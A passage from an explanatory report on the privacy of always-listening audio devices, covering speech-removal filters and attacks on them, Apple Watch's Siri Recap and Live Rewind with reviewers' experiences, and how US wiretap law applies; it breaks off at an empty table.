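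Boovaraghavan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Kirigami* (2024), cut out much smaller pieces. Their filter calculates the probability that each short frame of sound contains speech:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* / ‖*x*‖₁ + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strength of the sound at 128 frequencies, and dividing by ‖*x*‖₁, their total, removes the effect of volume. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If *p* reaches a threshold, the device discards the frame. The device keeps the gaps between words and any household sounds in them. The filter needs only 129 stored numbers and about 2 kilobytes of memory, so even a very cheap sensor could run it.

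The filter performed much worse in real rooms. Seven people spoke and performed activities in a laboratory, a workshop and a conference room. Running on a small chip, the basic filter removed only 23% of the speech. The team then added a step that reduces steady background noise, which raised the figure to 74%. The improved filter let through about a quarter of the speech, which is a lot for a privacy filter, and still discarded about 60% of the activity data.

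### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymization changes the voice but keeps the words. One simple method, named after the researcher Stephen McAdams, shifts the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, which help make a voice recognizable. In audio with *r* measurements a second, a resonance at frequency *f* corresponds to an angle φ = 2π*f*/*r*, which the software replaces with φ^α. With α = 0.8 and 16,000 measurements a second, a resonance at 1,000 Hz moves to about 1,206 Hz. More elaborate systems use a neural network to separate the words from the voice, then synthesize the same words in a different voice.

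Anonymization suits a device that has to send speech to a server for transcription, because the server can still recognize the words. For the same reason, it would do little to protect the friend in the café. A colleague who heard the recording could probably identify her from what she says about her job, even with her voice changed. Her accent and speech rhythm may also remain.

Tests can also make a disguise look stronger than it is if they use only ordinary speaker recognition, which may fail on a disguised voice. An attacker who has the same voice-changing software can disguise recordings of known people and train a recognizer on the results. Changing only the pitch, as Meta does for its reviewers, is even weaker because anyone who can guess the shift can reverse it.

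### Masking speech within the spectrogram

Switching off the microphone discards every frequency whenever someone speaks. But a voice doesn't fill the whole spectrogram. Much of its energy lies in narrow bands at multiples of its pitch, and the sound of a running faucet is still there between them. In September 2026, Nicolaou and Efstratiou presented a system that weakens speech in each small region of the spectrogram and keeps the rest. It starts from a simple description of the recording:

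*x*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *b*(*t*)

The recording *x* is the sum of the speech *s* and the background *b*, which here means the sounds worth keeping. The software converts *x* into a spectrogram *X*(*f*, τ), with one cell for each frequency *f* and moment τ. Each frame lasts 32 milliseconds, and a new one begins every 8. A neural network then gives every cell a value between 0 and 1, and these values form the mask *M*. The estimated background is

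*b̂* = iSTFT(*M* ⊙ *X*)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, and iSTFT converts the spectrogram back into sound. In the café, a cell containing mostly the friend's voice might be multiplied by 0.05, and one containing mostly the espresso machine by 0.95. The output is ordinary audio, so existing sound recognizers can use it without changes.

The network is a U-Net, a design first used on medical images. It shrinks the spectrogram in four steps, which lets the network relate each cell to a wide area around it, and then enlarges the spectrogram again. Direct connections between the two halves preserve fine detail.

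Training such a network normally requires recordings with and without speech, but collecting people's conversations at home would violate the privacy it is meant to protect. The researchers instead mixed household sounds with public recordings of people reading audiobooks, adding simulated room echoes and varying the loudness of the speech. Because they made the mixtures themselves, they had the exact background sound and could train the network to reproduce it. Training one model took about 1.3 hours on a single graphics card.

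### Three tests of the mask

The researchers tested the mask on the 2,000 short clips of ESC-50 and on recordings from the vacation home. They added speech by people whose voices the network had not trained on, with echoes measured in real rooms. They then tried to recover the speech in three ways:

- Three voice activity detectors, programs that label each moment as speech or not, looked for any speech that remained.
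- Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, transcribed what it could. Whisper sometimes produces words when nobody is speaking, and a few of these match the real words by chance, which sets a floor of 2.2% on the clips.
- A speaker-verification program compared the processed sound with other recordings of known people.

A verification program accepts two voices as a match when their similarity passes a set threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the program's error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts other people as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. An EER of 0 means perfect identification, and 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

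The table gives results for speech 5 decibels above the background, or about three times its power. Everyday speech is typically 5 to 15 decibels above the background. The researchers used two existing programs, the Facebook Denoiser and SepFormer, to isolate the speech, then subtracted it from the recording.

| Processing | Activity F1 (clips / home) | Words recovered (clips / home) | Speaker EER (clips / home) |
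|---|---|---|---|
| Background with no added speech | 0.685 / 0.798 | 2.2% / 3.0% | 0.495 / 0.498 |
| None | 0.233 / 0.178 | 89.0% / 89.2% | 0.055 / 0.040 |
| Muting when speech is detected | 0.324 / 0.048 | 4.5% / 9.1% | 0.496 / 0.480 |
| Subtracting SepFormer's estimate | 0.299 / 0.233 | 56.0% / 50.2% | 0.192 / 0.165 |
| Subtracting the Denoiser's estimate | 0.430 / 0.379 | 22.4% / 17.8% | 0.255 / 0.261 |
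| Mask | 0.574 / 0.661 | 5.2% / 6.8% | 0.438 / 0.409 |

The mask's main advantage over muting is that it preserves household sounds. On the clips, muting hid words about as well and speakers' identities somewhat better, but it made activities much harder to recognize. In the vacation home, muting gave worse results than leaving the speech in. The mask also hid more words than muting when speech was quiet. With speech 5 decibels below the background in the vacation home, Whisper recovered 22.3% of words after muting and 5.0% after masking.

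The researchers also checked whether processing alone might lower Whisper's accuracy. They converted recordings to a coarser spectrogram and back without removing speech, and Whisper still recovered 88.8% of words. The low figure for the mask therefore reflects missing speech.

The voice activity detectors gave different estimates of how much speech was left in the clips. One detected speech in only about 2% of the frames that had contained it before filtering, while another detected it in 11% to 13%. A company that tested its filter with only the first detector would overestimate how well the filter removes speech.

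The speaker results are less reassuring for a device that listens all day. An EER of 0.438 is close to chance, but it applies to a single clip. By a rough calculation, averaging the similarity scores of 100 clips from the same person would reduce the EER to about 0.06, nearly as low as for one unprocessed clip. This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that each clip provides independent evidence. Real clips are not fully independent, so an attacker would need more of them, but 100 five-second clips total little more than eight minutes. In the vacation home, male voices also seemed to retain more identifying information than female ones, though the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

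Speech from two people talking at once was harder to remove without damaging other sounds. With both voices 15 decibels above the background, activity F1 fell to 0.362 on the clips and 0.275 in the vacation home. The vacation home results may overstate how well the network would work in other homes, because it had trained on other recordings from the same house.

The real-home test used the phone recordings in which volunteers spoke while doing chores. The mask reduced the share of audio containing speech from 8.5% to 2.7% as measured by one detector, and from 20.0% to 10.6% as measured by another. Activity recognition barely changed, but the classifier already performed so poorly on these recordings that it had little room to get worse.

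The researchers also could not use Whisper to measure how many words remained, because it produced text for 95% of the recordings in which no detector had found speech, and they had no true transcripts to compare with its output. The evidence that the mask hides words therefore comes only from artificial mixtures.

### Recovering speech from supposedly safe audio

All of these tests used ordinary speech recognizers, which had never trained on the processed sound. A determined attacker could do better by training a recognizer on that sound, as Boovaraghavan and colleagues showed. They rebuilt four older kinds of privacy filter, ran about five hours of ordinary speech through each, and used the filtered audio and the correct text to continue training (fine-tune) Whisper.

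The table gives Whisper's word error rate after fine-tuning. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| What the filter keeps | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Everything (no filter) | 3.0% |
| Ten summary numbers for each 150 milliseconds | 29.3% |
| Ten simplified spectra a second | 32.1% |
| Only frequencies below 300 Hz | 48.2% |
| 1,000 measurements a second | 68.1% |

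The average error rate across the four filters was 44.43%. Given the ten summary numbers, the fine-tuned model transcribed "pizzerias are convenient for quick lunch" as "pitcheeers are convenient for a quick lunch", which hides very little. The low sampling rate protected speech best, but its 68% error rate is still much lower than the 96% for human listeners in the smartwatch study.

Even a bad transcript can reveal what people were talking about. In a study with ten participants, 90% on average could identify the topic when the transcript's error rate was below 80%. By that standard, the researchers' filter was safe only at its stricter settings. With the filter, the error rate after fine-tuning ranged from 69% at the setting that preserves activities best to 89% at the strictest.

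Boovaraghavan and colleagues based their filter, which keeps frequencies below 300 Hz, on PrivacyMic. The ultrasonic device keeps high frequencies instead, so their result doesn't show whether that device's protection works. An analog filter has the advantage of leaving an attacker less to train on, but someone would still have to test whether an attack succeeds.

Nicolaou and Efstratiou did not test fine-tuned recognizers, and they list this as future work. The 5.2% is what Whisper recovers without any adaptation, so it is not an upper limit. A mask value of 0.05 makes speech very faint in that cell but doesn't erase it, and a model trained on masked recordings might learn to use what is left. The remaining background noise would make this harder, but it would take a test to find out how much.

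Hiding words doesn't necessarily hide other information about the speaker. *FeatureSense* (2025) shows that software can still infer age and gender from masked speech. The September 2026 study did not measure this.

Features that seem harmless also need to be tested with attacks that try to recover speech or identity from them. Chhaglani and colleagues selected simple measurements, such as loudness and how often the sound wave crosses zero, and left out pitch because it can reveal details about the speaker. A classifier using these features reached 92% accuracy on ESC-50, but the team did not test the features against such attacks.

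### Processing locally, deleting quickly and sharing only model updates

Companies often rely on other protections that leave the speech in the audio but limit who can access it. On-device processing keeps recordings off the company's servers, so its contractors can't listen to them and a court can't order the company to hand them over. It doesn't protect the recordings from malicious software on the device, although sealed hardware like Apple's can make such an attack harder. It also doesn't stop the results from leaving the device through a backup or a shared calendar.

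Above all, on-device processing doesn't protect bystanders from the device's owner. If his phone transcribes strangers' conversation about a biopsy, he can read the transcript whether it was made on the phone or in a data center.

Deleting audio quickly limits what a thief, an investigator or a spouse can find later. If a device deletes audio after ten seconds, someone who seizes it gets at most ten seconds of sound. But software can extract a name or a diagnosis within those ten seconds and keep it for years. An intruder who already has access to the device can also copy the audio as it arrives.

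Deletion therefore works best when the device keeps very little else. Yasha Iravantchi told Raspberry Pi Official Magazine that the ultrasonic system records the time and the name of the object that turned on, and does not keep the sound.

Federated training addresses a different problem, which is how to improve a model without collecting everyone's recordings. Each device downloads the current model, trains it briefly on local audio and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. In the standard method, the server combines them as a weighted average:

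*w*ₙₑw = *w* + Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) Δₖ

Here *w* is the current model, Δₖ is the change from device *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of examples on that device, and *n* is the total across all devices. A company could use this to reduce false activations without paying contractors to listen to conversations.

Model updates can still reveal something about the recordings used to produce them. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from updates, especially those based on only a few examples. Companies can reduce the risk by using encryption that reveals only the combined update, or by adding random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

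Federated training can also conflict with short retention, because phones commonly train overnight while charging and would have to keep the day's recordings until then. Its protection also ends once the model is trained, and a speech recognizer trained this way can transcribe a guest as well as any other recognizer.

### Choosing a method for the task

**Alarms.** A smoke alarm detector only needs to output yes or no, so it can analyze a few seconds of sound on the device and delete them immediately. It should not switch off when people speak, since they are likely to shout during a fire. Masking may help the detector when they do. With speech 5 decibels above the background, the classifier in the September 2026 study detected 20% of sirens without the mask and 62% with it, compared with 85% when nobody was speaking. For breaking glass, it detected none without the mask and 42% with it,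 compared with 68% without speech.

That classifier was trained only on clean sounds, so a company should first test whether training on noisy ones solves the problem. A mask would be more useful for the recordings that some products send to the owner to check. The owner could still recognize a smoke alarm but would hear much less of what a guest was saying.

Some mistakes are acceptable in an activity log, so the device can use methods that discard more sound. Where special hardware is practical, an ultrasonic microphone is the best choice for recording which appliances someone uses. A watch can combine motion data with sound sampled at a low rate. If neither is suitable, masking on the device is better than switching off, but the company should still treat the masked sound as sensitive and delete it once the device has produced a label. The log can reveal a household's routines, so it should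 also be kept only for a limited time.

Logs meant to show whether an older person has company don't need to contain any words. Zhang, Bertley and colleagues (2025) used sound and motion from a smartwatch to detect conversations, with a macro-F1 of 82.0% in the laboratory and 77.2% in a more natural setting. Nicolaou and Efstratiou suggest storing only the share of each period that contains speech. With either method, a carer could learn that a resident had talked to someone that day without learning what they discussed.

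A device that makes transcripts cannot filter out speech before analyzing the audio, because it needs the words. It can still process speech locally, delete the audio and any voice features quickly, and disguise voices before sending anything to a server. It also needs to leave out the words of people who are not part of the conversation, because refusing to answer questions about them later would not remove their words from the transcript.

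The device could transcribe only people who have agreed and recorded a sample of their voice. It would compare each voice it picks up with those samples and discard speech that doesn't match before transcribing anything. This requires storing voiceprints for the owner and his friend, and briefly analyzing the strangers' voices too. The device would also make mistakes, particularly in a noisy café. But the strangers' biopsy result would usually stay out of the owner's notes, and he could still keep a record of what his friend said.

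## The Apple Watch that summarizes conversations

Apple has tried to build a watch that takes notes on conversations without giving its owner or Apple a recording of them. In September 2026, it announced Audio Intelligence, four listening features for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. Two recognize alarms and songs. Of the other two, Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, and Siri Recap summarizes conversations throughout the day. All four are off until the owner turns them on.

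The watches came out before the speech features were ready. *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (Snell, 2026) reported that both features first appeared on November 3, in a developer test version of watchOS 27.3. By December 7, Apple had issued a release candidate, normally the last test version before the public one, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases watchOS 27.3, tvOS 27.3, and visionOS 27.3 Release Candidates [Download]*. AppleInsider, in *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026), expected the public version later in December. Apple plans to label both features as beta even after the public release. They will work only in English at first and require a recent iPhone. Apple does not offer them in China and will not initially offer them in the European Union.

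### Live Rewind

Suppose the owner in the café wears a Series 12 instead of carrying a Bee, and the espresso machine drowns out his friend as she says which month she plans to leave her job. He double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch, and her sentence appears on the screen.

The sentence comes from the watch's rolling buffer. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) notes that the feature can recover only the last 15 seconds, which is all the buffer holds. After the double press, the watch and iPhone transcribe that audio without using a server. The watch also plays a chime, even in silent mode, and shows a full-screen animation to alert people nearby, but they have already spoken by then. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims. If the owner saves the text or asks Siri about it, it goes to Apple's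 cloud system, and the saved copy stays in the owner's Siri app.

At an ordinary speaking rate, 15 seconds is about 40 words. To transcribe a whole hour, an owner would have to double-press 240 times, with a chime each time, so Live Rewind is a poor tool for secretly recording a long conversation. The greater risk is that it captures a single private remark, such as a biopsy result, since it transcribes word for word and such a remark easily fits in 40 words.

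### Siri Recap

Siri Recap needs no press once the owner has turned it on. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes an 11-page paper, the *Audio Intelligence Privacy Overview*, in which Apple describes the process. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), by a writer who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, goes through the same paper in more detail. The steps are as follows:

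1. A small model on the watch detects that people nearby are talking. It doesn't transcribe or record anything.
2. Audio flows into a protected buffer. The watch encrypts it and sends it to the iPhone over a dedicated channel on top of Bluetooth.
3. A protected part of the iPhone decrypts the audio and transcribes it. A language model then condenses the transcript to less than half its length, and both devices delete the audio.
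4. The iPhone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud system for AI. It adds some context, such as calendar entries, what music is playing and a general label like "home" or "grocery store", but not a precise location.
5. A larger model writes the summary. The server returns it and deletes its own copy.

The owner reads the summaries in the Siri app. He can set them to delete automatically after up to seven days, or keep the ones he wants and export them to other apps.

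Apple says that Siri Recap doesn't produce a transcript. The owner doesn't receive one, but the phone does briefly make one. An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words, and nearly 4,500 of them could leave the phone and reach the server, far more than the owner will ever see.

The condensing step removes filler, repetition and anything that suggests tone. This helps privacy because the model in the cloud never receives a voice from which it could guess someone's age or health. But it also removes evidence of what people meant, such as whether a threat was a joke. In a CNN article reprinted in IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, objected that much of a conversation's meaning lies in the parts Apple might treat as inessential.

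### What protects the audio, and what outsiders can check

Apple calls the sealed compartment around its audio buffer the Secure Exclave. The watch and the iPhone each have one built into their chips to protect the audio even from malicious software that has taken over the operating system. For Siri Recap, the watch's compartment releases only encrypted audio that the phone's compartment can open, and the phone's compartment releases only condensed text.

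The Secure Exclave protects the sound but not the finished summary, which anyone who can unlock the owner's phone can read. Copies in iCloud are safer if the owner uses a passcode and two-factor authentication, because Apple then encrypts them end to end and doesn't hold the keys.

Protecting privacy is harder with Private Cloud Compute, since the text leaves the owner's hardware. With most cloud services, users rely on a company's promise not to keep or read their data. Apple publishes the software that its Private Cloud Compute servers run, so that security researchers can search it for anything that stores or copies requests. A phone sends a request only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running a published version. Owners can also export a log of the requests their devices have sent, including those from a watch, according to Apple's description of Apple Intelligence.

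This is much better than a promise alone, but it has limits. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that some Private Cloud Compute models, based on Google's Gemini, run on Nvidia hardware in Google's data centers. It is unclear whether Siri Recap uses any of them. If it does, the guarantee also depends on machines that Apple neither designed nor houses. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reported around the same time that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri outside Apple's demonstrations.

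Published server software is also easier to inspect than a sealed compartment in a chip. An examiner can search a watch and a phone for leftover audio, and *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* predicts that the search will find none. The paper made this prediction in September, before anyone outside Apple could test the features, and advises verifying a company's claim that it has no access to data.

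None of these checks would help the strangers at the next table. The checks could show that Apple handles the summary of their conversation about the biopsy as it promised, but not whether the watch should have summarized that conversation.

### Choices that affect bystanders

Apple says that it designed Audio Intelligence to protect people nearby as well as owners. Several of its choices do help them, within limits.

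| Choice in Siri Recap | How it helps a bystander | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker labels | The summary doesn't link remarks to voices | It can include names that people say aloud |
| Omission of some sensitive data | It should leave out financial details, ID numbers and passwords | The filter can miss things, and Apple's examples don't include health |
| Priority for the most audible conversation | The owner's own conversation should win over a passing one | When the owner is silent, another conversation may be the most audible |
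| Pausing for headphones | The watch stops summarizing while the owner listens to music or takes a call on them | It does nothing for people near an owner without headphones |
| Schedules by time and place | The owner can exclude evenings or his home | Only the owner can set or see the schedule |
| No use by anyone under 18 | A pupil can't use it on classmates | An adult's watch can still summarize what children say |

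Omitting speaker labels protects people less in small groups. If the owner had coffee with one friend and the note says someone will resign in the spring, he will know who it was. Omitting the label helps more if the note reaches someone who wasn't there, such as the friend's employer, who would have to work out whom it concerned.

Listening schedules rely on the owner to be considerate. In *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (Six Colors, 2026), Glenn Fleishman describes a gym whose signs ban live streaming and ask people who film their own exercises to keep others out of view. A similar rule for watches would be very difficult to enforce, because members can see a phone on a tripod and complain about it but can't tell whether someone's watch is summarizing conversations in the changing room.

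The priority rule matters most because it is the only one that decides whose conversation the watch summarizes. Siri Recap relies on signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are. Apple gives the example of a lecture in a quiet room, where the watch should summarize the lecturer even though the owner says nothing. The rule therefore picks the clearest speech nearby, which is often but not always the owner's conversation, rather than testing whether the owner is taking part.

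### What reviewers' watches summarized

Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media, wore an Apple Watch Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026 and set Siri Recap to listen all day. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes his chat with a barista in a café the following Monday. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared on his watch and phone, including how the barista had bought a copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* at a lower price. The barista did not know that the watch was listening.

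Cox then sat in a corner and typed. The watch summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not been paying attention and had not consciously heard some of these details.

At home, Cox's watch summarized his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The session summary included specifics, but the partner said it was inaccurate, and Cox found errors in other summaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Test* (2026), which reports on his article.

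Cox contrasts these results with Apple's statement that the watch favors conversations the owner is part of over those between people passing by. The two are compatible, because this preference matters only when the owner is also in a conversation, and Cox was typing in silence while the barista talked. The same goes for a therapy session in an otherwise quiet apartment. If this explanation is right, the watch did roughly what Apple built it to do, and better speech recognition would make the problem worse because the watch could pick up conversations farther away.

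The therapy session is the more serious breach of contextual integrity. The café customers knew that others could overhear them, but a client speaks to a therapist in confidence, in a setting meant for that, and here a partner's watch picked up the conversation. The therapist presumably hadn't agreed to this either.

IT Brief New Zealand's reprint describes a CNN reporter's experience using the feature for several weeks. She unexpectedly found a summary of a private talk with her husband, which got an important detail of someone's health wrong. She had turned the feature on herself but had forgotten about it more than once. It stays on until the owner turns it off or a schedule does. Another summary placed her at a music trivia night when she was at a karaoke party. After a friend told her about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, the summary identified the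 reporter as the producer.

The watch also mistakes audio from screens for real conversation. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Victoria Song of The Verge found it had summarized TikTok videos she was watching on her phone as though they were part of her own life. The CNN reporter's watch listed dialogue from a television show and a video game alongside real conversations. These mistakes are mostly funny, but the watch could also summarize a murder in a crime drama without marking it as fiction.

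Even accurate summaries left out a lot. Natalie Lung of Bloomberg, who spent a week with the features, played Siri Recap an Apple earnings call. According to Bergmann's *Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (2026), it produced 16 bullet points, none of which mentioned Apple's new folding iPhone, or the supply shortages and memory prices that came up repeatedly. Amazon's Bee, which Lung wore for comparison, kept far more detailed notes. In the CNN reporter's summary of her Thanksgiving plans, one bullet point said only that someone had given reassurance that there would be enough food. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limit how useful the feature is.

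She did find some summaries useful. One preserved a detail from a chat with a colleague that she wanted for an article, and a coworker who had missed a meeting said the summary gave her a good idea of it.

These reports all come from individual reviewers using beta software. Several reviewers independently ran into similar mistakes, but the reports can't show how often such mistakes happen. Reviewers also tend to write about the strangest results. Apple may correct some of the errors, but a release candidate was out by December 7, which left little time before the first public version.

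### Whose conversation is it?

Song attributes much of the confusion to Apple's decision, for privacy reasons, not to have Siri Recap learn the owner's voice. As a result, it struggles to tell when the owner is having a conversation. The watch's microphone picks up the owner, a friend, a barista and a television as voices of varying loudness, and nothing in the sound itself identifies the wearer.

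The obvious remedy is a voice check like the one suggested for transcripts, but using a sample of only the owner's voice. The watch would discard any conversation without that voice. This would probably have kept the barista's other customers, the therapy session and the TikTok videos out of the summaries.

Suppose a watch picks up 60 conversations a day and its owner takes part in 20 of them. On unfiltered clips, the speaker-verification program in Nicolaou and Efstratiou's tests was wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, the watch would lose about one of the owner's 20 conversations and let through about two of the other 40. It might do better, because a conversation offers more speech than a short clip, or worse, because a sleeve can muffle the sound.

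But the sample is a voiceprint, which Apple avoided using. A thief could use it to find the owner's voice in other recordings, and the owner can't change their voice the way they would change a password. Amazon's dispute in Illinois over Alexa's Voice ID shows that a company can end up in court over voiceprints even when it uses them for an ordinary purpose such as telling family members apart.

The check would also have practical drawbacks. It would discard lectures, because the owner doesn't speak during them, unless he could start a summary by hand. It also wouldn't separate two simultaneous conversations. If the owner is chatting with his friend while the strangers discuss the biopsy, his voice is present throughout, so the watch would have to work out who is answering whom, perhaps from the way people take turns.

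Still, a voice check seems better for bystanders than the current design. The owner can agree to store a voice sample, and the Secure Exclave is a suitable place to keep it. Bystanders haven't agreed to anything, and the current design may already transcribe their words and send a summary to a server. Briefly comparing their voices with the sample and then discarding the audio would take less information from them.

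Fixing the mistake about the musical would be harder to reconcile with Apple's principles. The model writes the summary without information about who said what, so it can easily attribute a friend's story to the owner. With a sample of the owner's voice, the phone could label the owner's remarks and leave everyone else's unlabeled. But in a conversation between two people, the unlabeled remarks must be the other person's. The labels would make the summary more accurate, but also better evidence of what the friend said.

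### Apple's case and the reply to it

Apple argues that it has avoided the worst feature of competing products, a detailed record of everything people say. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts Siri Recap with gadgets that record entire conversations. Without a recording, nobody can replay an argument, post it online or study the voices in it later. Courts obtained recordings from Amazon in the Echo cases, but Apple would have no Siri Recap recordings to hand over. Investigators could still seek the summaries on the owner's phone, but these are short, vague and possibly wrong, and many will be deleted automatically within a week.

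Bystanders share some of these benefits. The CNN reporter, who had also tried the Bee and a rival recorder, the Plaud NotePin, thought Siri Recap felt much less intrusive to her and to the people around her. The strangers in the café would surely prefer a vague note about a medical appointment to a full transcript of their conversation.

Privacy advocates reply that bystanders still have no say. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* argues that Apple has protected the owner's data from Apple, thieves and subpoenas, but has barely addressed the problem of people being summarized without their agreement. Siri Recap does not alert them with a chime or a light. Apple advises owners to consider those around them when a conversation might be private, which leaves the decision to the person who benefits from the notes. Calli Schroeder, who directs the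 AI and human rights program at the privacy group EPIC, doubts that any assistant can both learn more about its owner and preserve privacy. Raicu worries about how people will behave if they suspect that anyone they talk to might be "wearing a wire".

Deleting the audio protects everyone whose voice was in it, so the argument that the safeguards protect only the owner is slightly overstated. But it is right about control, because a safeguard can make a summary of the strangers' conversation less harmful without giving them any way to prevent it.

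Apple compares a summary to the notes someone might jot down after a conversation. The comparison is fair when the owner has been talking to a friend, because people have always been free to remember what a friend told them and write it down. It doesn't fit what happened to Cox, whose watch summarized things he hadn't heard. People who talk in cafés rely on the fact that nobody can write down a conversation they weren't listening to.

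A version of Siri Recap that worked like notes would cover only conversations the owner took part in, plus lectures and meetings he chose to turn it on for. It would leave out health information by default, as Siri Recap already tries to do with financial data, but owners who need such notes, for example after a doctor's appointment, could ask for them. That would keep the biopsy off the owner's phone. But his watch would still summarize his friend's plan to resign, which she was telling only to him, and she wouldn't know unless he told her.

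## Wiretap and eavesdropping law

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968, when listening in on strangers usually meant hiding a microphone or tapping a telephone line. The act still sets the minimum protection for private conversations in the United States, and states can add stricter rules. Jodka's *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face* finds no federal law and almost no state law written specifically for smart glasses. The same is largely true of watches and pendants, so courts have to apply rules meant for bugs and tape recorders.

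A court would have to decide whether the law protects the speech, whether a device acquired its contents, who acquired them, who consented, and whether an exception applies. In most states, an owner can be fairly sure of the answers when he records his own conversations, but not when his watch summarizes a conversation at the next table.

### Which speech the law protects

The federal act protects in-person speech that qualifies as an "oral communication". The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* describes this as speech by someone who shows that they expect nobody to be intercepting it, in circumstances that justify the expectation. A couple talking in their bedroom would qualify, but a guest giving a toast at a wedding would not.

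Private conversation in a public place is harder to classify. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), police had hidden a microphone at a family's graveside. A federal appeals court considered how loudly the mourners spoke, how close other people were, whether the mourners tried to keep their words private, and whether anyone would have needed technology to hear them. The family lost because it offered too little evidence on these points.

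The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) protects a "confidential communication", meaning a conversation in circumstances suggesting that at least one participant wants to keep it among the participants. It excludes conversations that the participants may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's supreme court held that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The subject need not be secret, so a chat about lunch behind a closed door can qualify. A loud discussion on a bus may not, even if it is about a biopsy.

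### Acquiring the contents on purpose

Under the federal act, intercepting a conversation means using a device to acquire its contents, by ear or in some other way. Contents are any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of what people said. Until Congress narrowed the definition in 1986, it also covered who was talking and the fact that they talked. A note that two people spoke from 3:05 to 3:40 therefore no longer counts as contents, though a one-line summary of their conversation plainly does.

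California's law bans using "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation. The eavesdropping ban covers people who listen without recording, but whether it applies to a watch that deletes its audio could depend on whether the watch counts as such a device.

Both laws apply only to intentional acts, so an owner who bumps a button and records a stranger by accident has not broken either. All-day listening is harder to excuse. In *People v. Superior Court*, a 1969 case about Section 632, California's supreme court held that a person acts intentionally if he knows with substantial certainty that his equipment will record a confidential conversation. An owner may want notes only on his own meetings, but after a week of reading summaries of other people's conversations, he knows that his watch records those too.

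He could also break federal law by sharing what the watch picked up. The U.S. Code's *§ 2511. Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) separately bans anyone from using or disclosing the contents of a conversation that they have reason to know was illegally intercepted.

### Who has to agree

Federal law requires one-party consent, which means that a participant, or anyone with a participant's prior permission, may record a conversation. California requires all-party consent. Jodka counts 13 states with all-party laws, and Tech Brew counts 11. The counts probably differ because some states have separate rules for phone calls and in-person conversations. Connecticut, for example, requires everyone's consent for calls but only one participant's in person, while Oregon does the reverse.

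People can consent to being recorded without saying so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions—Other Consensual Interceptions*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, gives the example of surveillance devices in banks and apartment houses. Someone who sees a recorder on the table and keeps talking has probably consented too. Jodka points out that implied consent as a defense depends on people being able to notice the device. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses, so an owner who records with them may lose his best defense.

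Consent must also come before recording starts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green traces this principle to *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, in which a court held that a visitor's agreement was invalid because a website had already begun collecting data. Live Rewind's chime has the same problem, since people hear it only after the watch has captured their words. The chime might support consent to recording whatever they say next.

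The federal one-party consent rule does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. If the owner records his friend to blackmail her, his own consent does not make the recording legal.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception also covers a recording that is itself the crime or tort. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business group, argued in a court brief that Congress had blackmail and espionage in mind, and that the interception cannot also be the criminal or tortious act. The brief is advocacy, but its argument has some merit, because the exception could override much of the rule if it covered every recording that invades privacy.

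### Hearing aids and penalties

Both laws exempt hearing aids. The federal exemption covers a hearing aid or similar device that corrects poor hearing "to not better than normal". A watch that captions a friend's words for a deaf owner arguably qualifies, since someone with normal hearing could have heard them from the same place. A watch that keeps a searchable record of everything said around him for a week probably doesn't, because normal hearing wouldn't give him such a record.

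A person who violates the federal act can face up to five years in prison. Victims can also sue, and under Section 2520 of the U.S. Code a court may award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, $100 for each day of violation, or $10,000, whichever is greatest. A first offense under California's Section 632 carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both.

California's Section 637.2 also lets victims sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of a bill on wearable recorders that the governor later vetoed. Fixed sums are useful because a person whose biopsy result ends up in a stranger's notes can seldom prove a financial loss, but the total can become very large. If a watch summarized 40 of other people's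 conversations a day and a court found every one confidential, the owner would owe at least $200,000 for each day of use. A judge might well read the law narrowly to avoid that result.

### Four situations

The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to four common situations.

| Situation | Federal act | California |
|---|---|---|
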